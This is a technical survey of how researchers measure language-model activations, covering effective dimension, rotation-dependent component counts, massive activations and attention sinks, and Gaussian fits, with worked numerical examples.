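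Nobody knows the true dimension for real data, so the remaining tests measure stability instead. Chun and colleagues subsampled four sets of brain recordings, from a mouse, macaques and humans viewing natural images, and the corrected estimate changed least as the number of images or recording sites varied. Noise in the recordings is a separate source of bias. If each stimulus is shown twice, their method can multiply responses across the two trials so that noise that is independent between trials averages out.

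The language-model test used the last-token activations of Llama 3 mentioned earlier, for 483 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. Chun and colleagues computed the dimension separately for each of nine languages and averaged the results. All 4,096 coordinates were available, so the inputs were the only source of sampling bias. As the theory predicts, correcting for inputs alone did as well as the full correction, and correcting for neurons alone did no better than the naive estimate.

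With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the naive estimate was far too low against the corrected one. It kept the overall rise and fall across layers, but the corrected estimate also showed finer differences. The naive estimate from 48 sentences cannot exceed 47, so it flattens any higher peak, while the corrected estimate has no such limit.

This is good evidence that the correction makes estimates from few and many FLORES+ sentences comparable. The evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of text, because the correction can only recover the dimension of the population the inputs came from.

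### Rotations and other changes of coordinates

Some measurements depend on the coordinates used for the activations, however many inputs there are. Rotating the residual stream and the weights together, as described earlier, doesn't change a model's behaviour. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, describes which rotations are allowed. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root mean square. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so any rotation works once the scale factors that follow RMSNorm have been merged into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so a rotation must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed.

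Because rotation preserves the covariance eigenvalues, total variance, participation ratio, effective rank and every other measure computed only from the spectrum stay the same.

More general linear maps change the spectrum. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, halving the activations along the first principal direction makes them 1 and 1, and the participation ratio rises from 1.47 to 2. Rescaling principal directions in this way can turn any spectrum without zeros into any other.

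Some parts of a network allow such maps without any change in behaviour. Karasan mentions neurons whose output scales in proportion to their input, as it does in ReLU neurons for positive factors. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the neuron's variance 100 times larger. Three uncorrelated neurons with equal variance have a participation ratio of 3, which falls to 1.04 after this change to one of them. Participation ratios inside ReLU layers, like some of those in *NerVE*, therefore depend on the particular weights that training produced as well as on the function the network computes.

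### Counting components above a noise level

Researchers sometimes count the eigenvalues that are too large to be noise instead of correcting an effective dimension. One possible cutoff is the upper end of the Marchenko–Pastur range, which *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as its reference for noise-like activations. A direction produces an eigenvalue above this cutoff only if its true variance exceeds σ²(1 + √c), where σ² is the noise variance and c is the number of coordinates divided by the number of inputs. The paper gives this threshold for the variance added to the noise, but it applies to the total variance. With 483 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the total must exceed about 3.9 times the noise variance. The cutoff assumes that the noise is independent and has equal variance in every coordinate, which may not be true of real activations.

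Parallel analysis builds the reference from the data instead. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) traces the method to Horn in 1965 and the popular shuffling version to Buja and Eyuboglu in 1992. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets out the steps:

1. Centre the activation matrix and shuffle the entries of each column separately. Each coordinate keeps its values, but the values in a row no longer belong to the same input.
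2. Repeat the shuffling, 19 times by default, and compute the singular values of each shuffled matrix.
3. Compare the largest singular value of the real data with the largest ones from the shuffled matrices. If it exceeds a chosen percentile of them, count one component and compare the second largest, and so on.
4. Stop at the first component that fails.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains that shuffling leaves independent noise statistically unchanged but destroys the correlations that a shared component creates. Dobriban proves that, in certain models with many variables, the method reliably selects large components but misses smaller ones. A very large component can also hide others, a problem called shadowing. Shuffling keeps the variance that the large component adds to each column, which raises the reference for every later comparison.

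The reference also depends on the choice of coordinates. Karasan shows that the average covariance matrix of the shuffled data has the original variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A rotation changes those variances, so it changes the reference, but it doesn't change the eigenvalues of the original data's covariance matrix.

In the four-token example from the first section, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and both coordinates have variance 2.5. With many more inputs and the same covariance, the shuffled eigenvalues would both be close to 2.5, so parallel analysis would count one component. Rotating the data by 45 degrees makes the coordinate variances 4 and 1. The largest shuffled eigenvalue is then always at least 4, so the data's largest eigenvalue, which is still 4, does not exceed it and the count is zero.

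In general, the largest eigenvalue of the average shuffled covariance can lie anywhere between the mean and the largest of the unshuffled covariance's eigenvalues, depending on the rotation. Karasan also proves that no reference built only from the activation matrix can keep each coordinate's values without depending on the choice of coordinates. Any direction can be rotated onto a coordinate axis, so a reference that kept these values in every coordinate system would have to keep the values along every direction. That would fix the whole set of points, including their correlations. The proof applies to models with RMSNorm, where all rotations are allowed. A Gaussian reference with equal variance in all directions doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it doesn't keep each coordinate's values.

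### How much rotation changes the counts

Karasan tested the effect on the document retrieval task of deciding whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method uses parallel analysis to choose how many leading directions of the passage's token activations to keep. It then scores the passage by how much of the answer's activations lies in those directions. A passage counts as containing the evidence if its score exceeds a threshold set on separate questions.

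The experiment covered three question-answering datasets and five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model was tested on 100 passages per dataset, half with the evidence and half without. Karasan applied five rotations to each model and verified that its outputs on test prompts stayed the same apart from tiny numerical errors. The table gives the medians over the 75 combinations of model, dataset and rotation.

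| Effect of a rotation | Median share |
|---|---|
| Passages whose component count changed | 79% |
| Passages whose classification changed | 26% |
| Questions where the ranking of the two passages reversed | 10% |

Repeating the shuffling with a different random seed, without any rotation, changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the 1,200 classifications, so random shuffling explains little of the effect.

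The main experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shuffled reference, however, because the method first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. That step gives different results after a rotation, so the real eigenvalues can change too. In a control, Karasan centred the data without rescaling it, which kept the real eigenvalues fixed, and applied one rotation to each of the four models that use RMSNorm. The component count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, which is strong evidence that the reference alone can change the count.

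The changes were often small. In the main experiment, the median count was 39 before rotation and 37 after, and the median change for a passage was 2. The decision threshold stayed at the value chosen before rotation, so some of the 26% disagreement may come from a general shift in scores that a new threshold would correct for. The much lower rate of reversed rankings would be consistent with this.

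These results are not evidence against measures that depend only on the covariance spectrum. Karasan tested two rotation-invariant scores. One keeps enough principal directions to cover 90% of the variance, and the other gives less weight to weak directions without a hard cutoff. Rotation changed both by less than one part in ten million. They also separated the two kinds of passage about as well as parallel analysis did, with median AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.712 compared with 0.703. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the evidence scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance.) The participation ratio and the effective rank wouldn't change under rotation either, although they would still have their sampling biases.

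Standardizing activations before computing the participation ratio makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, even though the formula uses only eigenvalues. The four-token example has a participation ratio of 1.47 both before and after the 45-degree turn. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation leaves the ratio at 1.47 in the original coordinates but raises it to 2 in the rotated ones.

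## How a few extreme tokens and the mean dominate covariance

An effective dimension can be badly wrong even when the sample is large and the measure is rotation-invariant. Variance grows with the square of distance, so one token far from the others can account for most of it, and language models routinely produce such tokens. A mean far from the origin has a similar effect on any measure computed without subtracting the mean. Either can make activations look almost one-dimensional even when the ordinary tokens vary in hundreds of directions.

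### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few coordinates of a few tokens take values thousands of times larger than the rest. They call these values massive activations, where "activation" means a single number instead of a whole vector. They loosely define a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, a predecessor of Llama 3, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values were massive, always in the same two coordinates. Massive activations occur at different tokens in different models.

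| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, punctuation, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Models can develop massive activations on the first token even when it isn't a BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, a marker that often comes before the text. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found them on the first token in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same in LLaMA-3.2-1B when they left out the BOS token and used five random tokens as input.

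In LLaMA2-7B, the massive values appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They also depend little on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends on these values but seems to use them as constants.

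Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks. In an attention layer, each token distributes weights that sum to one over itself and the tokens before it. Xiao and colleagues reported in 2023 that much of this weight goes to the first token, regardless of the token's meaning. A token that receives weight in this way is called an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens that have massive activations, including later ones such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B.

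### Where massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the extreme values to particular blocks of the network. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream. They stay there because later blocks only add to the stream, until one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block 4 creates the massive activations and block 62 cancels them, and both are feed-forward.

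For a token with massive activations, each affected output coordinate of such a block is approximately λ(s·h)², where h is the token's normalized input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large gain. The affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so a token whose input points along s gets extreme values in all of them.

The formula assumes that the block's nonlinear function barely changes its inputs for these tokens. Mao and colleagues examined six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found this roughly true of only one. They attribute massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 for the first token of one random sequence, while every other coordinate of that token was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, it produced massive activations if the largest entry was in coordinate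 894, but not if it was in either of two control coordinates. This is good evidence about what triggers the block, but it doesn't explain how the first token gets a large value in that coordinate.

Shi and colleagues trace the massive values in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the normalization step before the feed-forward block amplifies the first token and the block then amplifies it much further. After that, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input. According to *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), one reason the massive values plateau for many layers is that later feed-forward blocks don't adjust their output in response to them.

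Researchers still disagree about whether models need massive activations. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced the usual attention function with one whose weights needn't sum to one. This removed attention sinks entirely and greatly reduced the extreme values. Performance was about the same with 340 million parameters but worse with 1.8 billion. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that either attention sinks or massive activations can be suppressed without harming language modelling. By contrast, Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave small models a separate protected stream for their output, and a smaller outlier on the first token reappeared there. Two architectures can therefore have very different covariance spectra because of one token, even if they represent ordinary text similarly.

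### How one long vector forces a low entropy

Skean and colleagues found that the entropy of the tokens within a prompt drops in the middle layers and then recovers, a pattern called a compression valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a BOS vector with a large enough norm must produce such a drop.

Their theorem concerns the matrix of token vectors from one text, without centring. Let M be the squared length of the BOS vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the BOS direction, from 0 if the other tokens are at right angles to it to 1 if they are all parallel to it. Then

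σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix. The proof is short. Adding up the squared lengths of all tokens along the BOS direction gives M + αR, and σ₁² is the largest such sum for any direction, so it can't be smaller.

The total squared length is M + R. The leading direction therefore has a share of at least p = (M + αR)/(M + R). For a given leading share, the entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly over all the other directions. If the matrix has rank r, this gives the bound

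H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1).

Suppose a text has 99 tokens of length 1 and a BOS token of length 100 at right angles to them. Then M = 10,000, R = 99 and α = 0, so at least 99% of the squared length lies in one direction. The entropy is at most about 0.10 nats, out of a possible ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The effective rank is therefore at most about 1.1 and the participation ratio at most 1.02. These bounds hold even if the other 99 tokens are all at right angles to one another, and so have an effective dimension of 99 on their own.

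The theorem allows for only one extreme token. With several, the matrix is close to a matrix whose rank is at most the number of extreme tokens, so its entropy is still low but its effective rank can be above 1.

### BOS length and entropy in real models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the length of the BOS vector, the entropy and the strength of attention sinks at every layer of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using about 7,500 grade-school maths problems. Entropy fell at the layers where the BOS vector became extremely long. The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in BOS length and in entropy averaged −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. LLaMA3 8B was an outlier because its BOS vector is very long at almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. The results were similar for code, general prose and harder maths problems.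 Three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but those checks used a single prompt.

In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the theoretical bound on entropy nearly equalled the measured value. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because it means the BOS length alone is enough to account for the low entropy in those layers.

Removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the BOS token in LLaMA3 8B kept the BOS vector at most twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, compared with about 100 times as long normally. Entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. The paper describes these entropies both as bits and as normalized values, so the contrast matters more than the unit. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in stages, and removing one stage restored only part of the entropy.

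The valley depends on the length of the BOS vector relative to the other token vectors. In Gemma 7B, for example, the BOS vector is long from the start, and the valley appears when the other vectors become shorter.

### Why centring does not remove an extreme token

The theorem is about uncentred matrices, but subtracting the mean does not solve the problem. Centring removes anything that is the same for all tokens. A massive activation is nearly the same across texts, but it appears in only a few tokens of each, so it still counts as variation when those tokens are pooled with ordinary ones.

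Suppose the ordinary tokens form a cloud with total variance 1, and a fraction f of all tokens lies at one point at distance D from the cloud's centre. After centring, the extreme tokens account for fD²/(1 + fD²) of the total variance. If one token in 1,000 lies at distance 100, then fD² = 10 and the share is 10/11, or 91%. The table gives the share at other distances, and the participation ratio for a cloud that varies equally in 200 directions.

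| Distance of one token in 1,000 | Share of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 81 |
| 32 | 51% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 91% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.0 |

Sampling more texts doesn't help, because each one adds another first token. Longer texts reduce f, but at distance 100 each text would need 10,000 tokens for the share to fall to one half.

Using only first tokens as rows wouldn't solve the problem either, because one coordinate could still dominate the covariance. In LLaMA2-7B, the extreme coordinate has a standard deviation of 141, which is small compared with its mean of 2,557 but far larger than the 0.3 to 0.6 of the more typical values that Sun, Chen and colleagues tracked.

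These calculations are a reason to be cautious about very low effective dimensions. For instance, Quemy's participation ratio of 1.4 for GPT-2 small could describe ordinary text, but a few extreme tokens would also produce a value that low.

### The shared mean and anisotropy

If all activations contain the same large vector, they point in similar directions, so the cosine similarity between any two of them is high. This is the usual meaning of anisotropy. Eliasof cites work from 2019 that found anisotropy in several language models, and a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel that found that a few "rogue" coordinates can dominate similarity measurements.

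If vectors have a high average cosine similarity, their uncentred dimension must be low. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean, and the leading uncentred direction accounts for at least that share of the total squared length. With an average cosine of 0.9, the uncentred participation ratio can't exceed 1/0.9² = 1.23. After centring, the same vectors might have a participation ratio of 200.

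Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead define "anisotropy" as the share of the leading singular direction. The two definitions can disagree completely. If all 100 tokens in the earlier example are at right angles to one another, their average cosine is 0, but the leading direction's share is 99%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values in many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates contained massive activations. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy because centring removes the constant part of an outlier feature but leaves most of the variance that a massive activation creates.

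### Comparing the remedies

In this example, the earlier cloud of 200 equal directions has its mean at distance 3 from the origin, and one token in 1,000 lies at distance 100 from that mean in an unrelated direction. With enough tokens to make sampling error negligible, the participation ratio depends on the treatment as follows.

| Treatment | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| Centring only | 1.2 |
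| Dropping the extreme tokens only | 1.2 |
| Scaling every vector to length 1 only | 1.2 |
| Dropping the extreme tokens, then centring | 200 |
| Scaling every vector to length 1, then centring | 194 |

Correcting only one of the two problems makes the estimate slightly worse than doing nothing, because it leaves one dominant direction instead of two.

Dropping the extreme tokens from the covariance calculation is the easiest remedy to interpret, but it requires knowing which ones they are. Leaving out the first position is enough for LLaMA2-13B but not for Mistral-7B, where punctuation and some common words also have massive activations. A cutoff based on vector length, such as a large multiple of the median, is safer than a fixed list of positions. The dropped tokens should stay in the model's input, because if the BOS token is missing, the first word is likely to develop the massive activations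 instead.

Engineers already treat the first tokens separately for practical reasons. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) uses PCA to compress the keys and values that attention layers store while generating text. PCA lost more information about the first few tokens than about later ones. At 64-fold compression, compressing the first four tokens along with the rest drastically lowered Llama 3.1 8B's benchmark scores.

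Scaling vectors to length 1 needs no list of tokens, and it resembles the normalization that many models apply before each layer. It does discard real differences in length, so the total variance no longer measures the original spread. (Detectors of unusual inputs use the same step, with different trade-offs.)

The order of centring and scaling can also matter in a short text. In the example with 99 ordinary tokens and a BOS token of length 100, the BOS token contributes a hundredth of its vector to the mean, a component of length 1. Subtracting the mean gives every ordinary token a component of length 1 in the opposite direction. If all the tokens were originally at right angles, centring and then scaling to length 1 leaves about half of the total squared length along the BOS direction, while scaling first leaves only 1%.

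Robust covariance estimators automatically limit the influence of distant points. One standard method, the minimum covariance determinant, searches for a subset of at least half the rows whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and estimates the covariance from those rows. The subset must have more rows than there are coordinates, because otherwise its determinant is always zero. With 4,096 coordinates, the method needs thousands of tokens and a lot of computation.

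An alternative that needs less computation is to centre the rows on their spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and then scale each row to length 1. A single extreme token barely moves this median, so the problem with the order of steps largely disappears. However, any robust method can also suppress rare tokens that differ for meaningful reasons.

### Do the middle layers lose information?

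One very long vector can make the entropy of the whole token matrix low even if the ordinary tokens keep all their variety. The valley in the middle layers therefore doesn't by itself show that the model discards detail there, as the word "compression" suggests. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley partly in this way, as a phase that keeps high-level context and removes redundancy. The late recovery is also ambiguous, because the ordinary tokens grow in the last layers until the BOS vector is less than ten times as long as they are, which would raise the entropy even if their directions didn't change.

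The most direct test would be to delete the BOS row from an unmodified model's token matrix and recompute the entropy. The LLaMA3 8B intervention is close to this, but it changes the model's later computation as well as the measurement.

In Eliasof's results, the effective rank of a prompt's tokens was lowest at an intermediate depth in 99.97% of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model when the matrix was centred, and in 85.7% when it wasn't. The shared mean therefore can't be the whole explanation. Centring and then scaling each token to length 1 still left such a minimum in 91.3%. A single dominant first token could still be responsible, because the matrices cover all token positions and centring before scaling lets a long first vector affect every other token.

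Some of Eliasof's other findings would fit that explanation. Rewording the prompt or changing the answer options didn't move the minimum, and in Pythia-410M the minimum was absent before training. Massive activations also depend little on the input and develop during training.

Chun and colleagues found a mid-layer rise in Llama 3 using only last tokens. This supports the same conclusion, but it concerns variation between texts, so it doesn't rule out compression within one text. Last tokens can also have massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop has them, and it is often the last token of a one-sentence text.

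Tests of the model's behaviour give clearer evidence that the ordinary tokens still carry information the model uses later. Eliasof copied the internal vectors of a replacement answer option into the original prompt at the layer of lowest effective rank, changing nothing else. The model then preferred the replacement in about one in ten cases. In another test, he kept only the leading 25% of directions across token positions at that layer, and accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, so some of this information lies in directions with little variance.

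Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations and found that they were most accurate at 25–75% of the network's depth, where entropy is low. They suggest that compression makes the relevant features easier to read. That may be right, but entropy can't show it when one token dominates the matrix, because it then contains almost no information about how the other tokens vary.

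## Whether activations follow a Gaussian distribution

A Gaussian fit assumes that activations follow a bell curve in every direction. Estimates of how rare extreme activations are and how much volume the activations fill depend on this assumption, and both can be badly wrong even when the mean and covariance are exact. Published descriptions of real activations range from nearly Gaussian to extremely heavy-tailed, partly because researchers have plotted different sets of numbers.

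### Reasons to expect a bell curve

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is approximately Gaussian. Activations contain many such sums. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, and each coordinate of a layer's output is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The approximation fails when a few terms are much larger than the rest, as with massive activations.

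Suppose the weights of a randomly initialized network are redrawn many times while the input stays fixed. As the layers get wider, the distribution of a given coordinate's value before the nonlinear function approaches a Gaussian. A Gaussian fit, however, describes many inputs to one trained network. The wide-network limit doesn't cover that case, because the randomness in the limit comes from the weights, and training makes the weights depend on one another.

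Another reason is that, under mild conditions, most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian, whether or not the data come from a neural network. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved this in 1984 for data in which most of the centred points have about the same length and most pairs are nearly at right angles.

To see why, take one point x in d dimensions and a random direction w of length 1. A vector g of d independent standard normal numbers, divided by its length, gives such a w. The dot product g·x is exactly Gaussian with variance |x|², and the length of g is close to √d, so w·x is approximately Gaussian with variance |x|²/d. When the points are nearly at right angles to each other, their projections onto the same w are nearly independent, so a histogram of the projections follows the same bell curve.

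For example, if each coordinate of 1,000-dimensional data is +1 or −1 at random, the data aren't Gaussian, but a random weighted sum of the coordinates still has a bell-shaped histogram. Most high-dimensional clouds produce such a histogram when projected at random, so it is only weak evidence that activations are Gaussian, while a histogram with a different shape is stronger evidence that they aren't.

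### When a few inputs have much larger activations

If the points differ in length, the variance of w·x differs between them, and the histogram is a blend of narrow and wide bell curves, called a scale mixture. Suppose that along some direction 99% of inputs have variance 0.5 and 1% have variance 50.5, all with mean zero. The total variance is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50.5 = 1, so the Gaussian fit has a standard deviation of 1. The first group has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the fit is 41% too wide for 99% of inputs.

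| Distance from the mean | True share of inputs beyond it | Share under the Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 32% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.68% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 0.57% | 0.0063% |
| 6 | 0.40% | 0.0000002% |

The fit predicts too many moderately unusual values and far too few extreme ones. It underestimates the number of values beyond 4 by a factor of about 90, and the number beyond 6 by a factor of about two million.

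The usual measure of heavy tails is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for any Gaussian, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. A Gaussian with variance v has an average fourth power of 3v², so the scale mixture has a kurtosis of 3 × (0.99 × 0.5² + 0.01 × 50.5²) ≈ 77 and an excess kurtosis of about 74.

An excess kurtosis of 0 doesn't establish that a distribution is Gaussian. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, √3 with probability 1/6 and −√3 with probability 1/6 has a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 0, although it takes only three values.

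### Pooled values, single coordinates and projections

"The distribution of activations" can refer to at least three histograms.

| Histogram | What it contains | What a bell curve would show |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All coordinates together, for one or many tokens | Almost nothing about variation between inputs |
| Single coordinate | One coordinate across inputs | One of the conditions for a Gaussian holds |
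| Random projection | A random weighted sum of the coordinates, across inputs | Little, since most high-dimensional data give one |

Activations follow a multivariate Gaussian only if every weighted sum of their coordinates has a Gaussian distribution across inputs. A histogram that pools values from all coordinates doesn't test this. It can look Gaussian when the joint distribution isn't, or look non-Gaussian when the joint distribution is Gaussian.

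Suppose an activation vector has 100 independent Gaussian coordinates, 99 with variance 0.5 and one with variance 50.5. Its pooled histogram is identical to that of the scale mixture above, with an excess kurtosis of 74, even though a Gaussian with the right covariance matrix fits the activations exactly. The pooled histogram looks the same whether a few coordinates are large or a few inputs produce large activations, and a covariance matrix correctly describes only the first case.

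Conversely, a histogram that pools all coordinates can look Gaussian when the activations are not. For example, if v is a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and every activation is either v or −v, the pooled histogram closely follows a bell curve, but each coordinate takes only two values across inputs.

### Evidence from pooled coordinates

Pooled histograms of GPT-2's residual stream, published in 2023, looked nearly Gaussian apart from some extreme outliers. The outliers appeared in the same few coordinates at different tokens and layers, which suggests that they depend more on the coordinate than on the input.

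Tails were heavier than a Gaussian's in later fits. For three Pythia models, the logistic distribution or a close relative fitted best in 85% of cases. The logistic distribution resembles a Gaussian but has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. For three GPT-2 models, 37% of cases were closer to a Student's t distribution with few degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. Small secondary peaks also appeared on both sides of the main one. Coordinates with large, nearly constant values would produce such peaks.

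These fits are good evidence that the pooled values aren't Gaussian, but only weak evidence against a multivariate Gaussian, because pooling Gaussian coordinates with unequal variances also produces heavy tails.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tests how the choice of coordinates affects the shape of the activation distribution in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. They computed the kurtosis across coordinates for each token, then averaged over many tokens. The average was far above 3, the value for a Gaussian, in the model's own coordinates, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

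The experiment shows that the extreme values line up with particular coordinate axes, but the value of 3 is not evidence that activations are Gaussian across inputs. Randomly rotating any fixed vector gives it a random direction, whose coordinates are approximately Gaussian. Even activations that took only the two values v and −v would therefore give a value near 3.

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. The researchers tentatively attribute the heavy tails to Adam, an optimizer that scales its updates separately for each weight, which makes the updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes.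 If they are right, much of the heavy tail in the pooled activations is a by-product of training.

*DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contrast in larger models, including several from the Llama family. The paper is about quantization, which represents numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. It reports that the raw values are close to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, exponential tails and an excess kurtosis of 3, and that rotated values are close to Gaussian. It also trains a rotation that pushes the values towards a uniform distribution, which has lighter tails than a Gaussian. Such rotations don't change the output of an unquantized model, so the shape of the pooled histogram depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

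The same caution applies to the largest kurtosis figures. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) measured BERT-base, an older language model whose activations have 768 coordinates, on 64 inputs. From the embeddings to layer 11, kurtosis rose from 9 to 271, and the share of total squared size in the top 1% of coordinates rose from 15% to 55%.

That concentration could explain the kurtosis without any unusual inputs, if each layer's kurtosis is calculated by pooling its coordinates. Suppose every coordinate is Gaussian with mean zero. If the top 1%, about eight coordinates, shared their 55% equally, the pooled kurtosis would be about 88. If one of the eight had nearly all of the 55%, it would be about 700. The measured kurtosis of 271 lies between these values.

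### Evidence across inputs

The most relevant measurements come from *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026), which reports the kurtosis of individual coordinates for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. In most combinations, the excess kurtosis was below about 0.3, so by this measure the individual coordinates are close to Gaussian. This result differs greatly from the pooled figures.

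Activations in some layers were clearly not Gaussian, though. In ESM3, a protein model, excess kurtosis was near zero in early and late layers but peaked at about 1.4 in the middle. Simon and colleagues projected ESM3's activations onto 5,000 random directions and recorded the largest of 100,000 values for each direction. For Gaussian data, this largest value is typically 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. At layer 29, where excess kurtosis was 1.11, the median across directions was 8.0 standard deviations.

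This is stronger evidence than a bell-shaped projection would be, because random projections of high-dimensional data normally look closer to Gaussian than the data itself. If the principal components were independent and had equal excess kurtosis, a random projection would keep only about 3/PR of that kurtosis, where PR is the participation ratio, or 1.5% with 200 effective dimensions. Heavy tails in a random projection therefore suggest either that a few directions account for most of the variance or that some inputs are extreme in many directions at once, as in a scale mixture. Across ESM3's layers, the kurtosis of single coordinates had a correlation of 0.97 with that of random projections.

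Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, are more optimistic about Gaussian fits in language models. They show histograms from two layers of Llama 3.1-8B with Gaussian curves drawn over them, and describe the match as loose. Their better evidence is a method that relies on it. While generating text, a model stores a key vector k for each earlier token. It compares each new token's query vector q with these keys, and the attention weight is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is here the length of the query vector. If future queries are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average of this expression is

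exp(μ·k/√d + kᵀΣk/(2d)).

The method uses this formula to delete the keys that future tokens are least likely to need. On a benchmark of long-context tasks, Llama 3.1-8B scored 95.3 with all its keys and 92.2 with half of them deleted.

An average of exponentials is very sensitive to heavy tails. For the scale mixture above, the average of eˣ is about 900 million, compared with 1.65 under the Gaussian fit. Because the method works, tails that extreme are unlikely along the directions that affect its results. But the method only has to rank the keys, and a ranking can be accurate despite large errors in the individual averages. With 90% of the keys deleted, its score fell to 30.6, while a rival method that compares keys with one another scored 61.1.

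### Why residual connections could preserve heavy tails

Summation makes activations more Gaussian, yet heavy tails can persist. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) attributes these tails to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

Their argument begins with a layer that has no such path. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights a₁, …, a_d whose squares add up to 1. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance and excess kurtosis κ, the output's excess kurtosis is

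κ(a₁⁴ + … + a_d⁴).

If the d weights are equal in size, each fourth power is 1/d² and their sum is 1/d. Mixing 1,024 inputs this way would reduce an excess kurtosis of 74 to 0.07. If a single weight dominates, the sum is close to 1 and the tails hardly change, so the argument requires dense mixing, in which many inputs contribute.

A residual connection adds the old coordinate back without mixing it. If the layer's contribution is independent of the old coordinate, close to Gaussian and equal to it in variance, the sum has one quarter of the old excess kurtosis, or about 19 instead of 0.07. If the contribution has only a tenth of the old variance, the sum has an excess kurtosis of 61.

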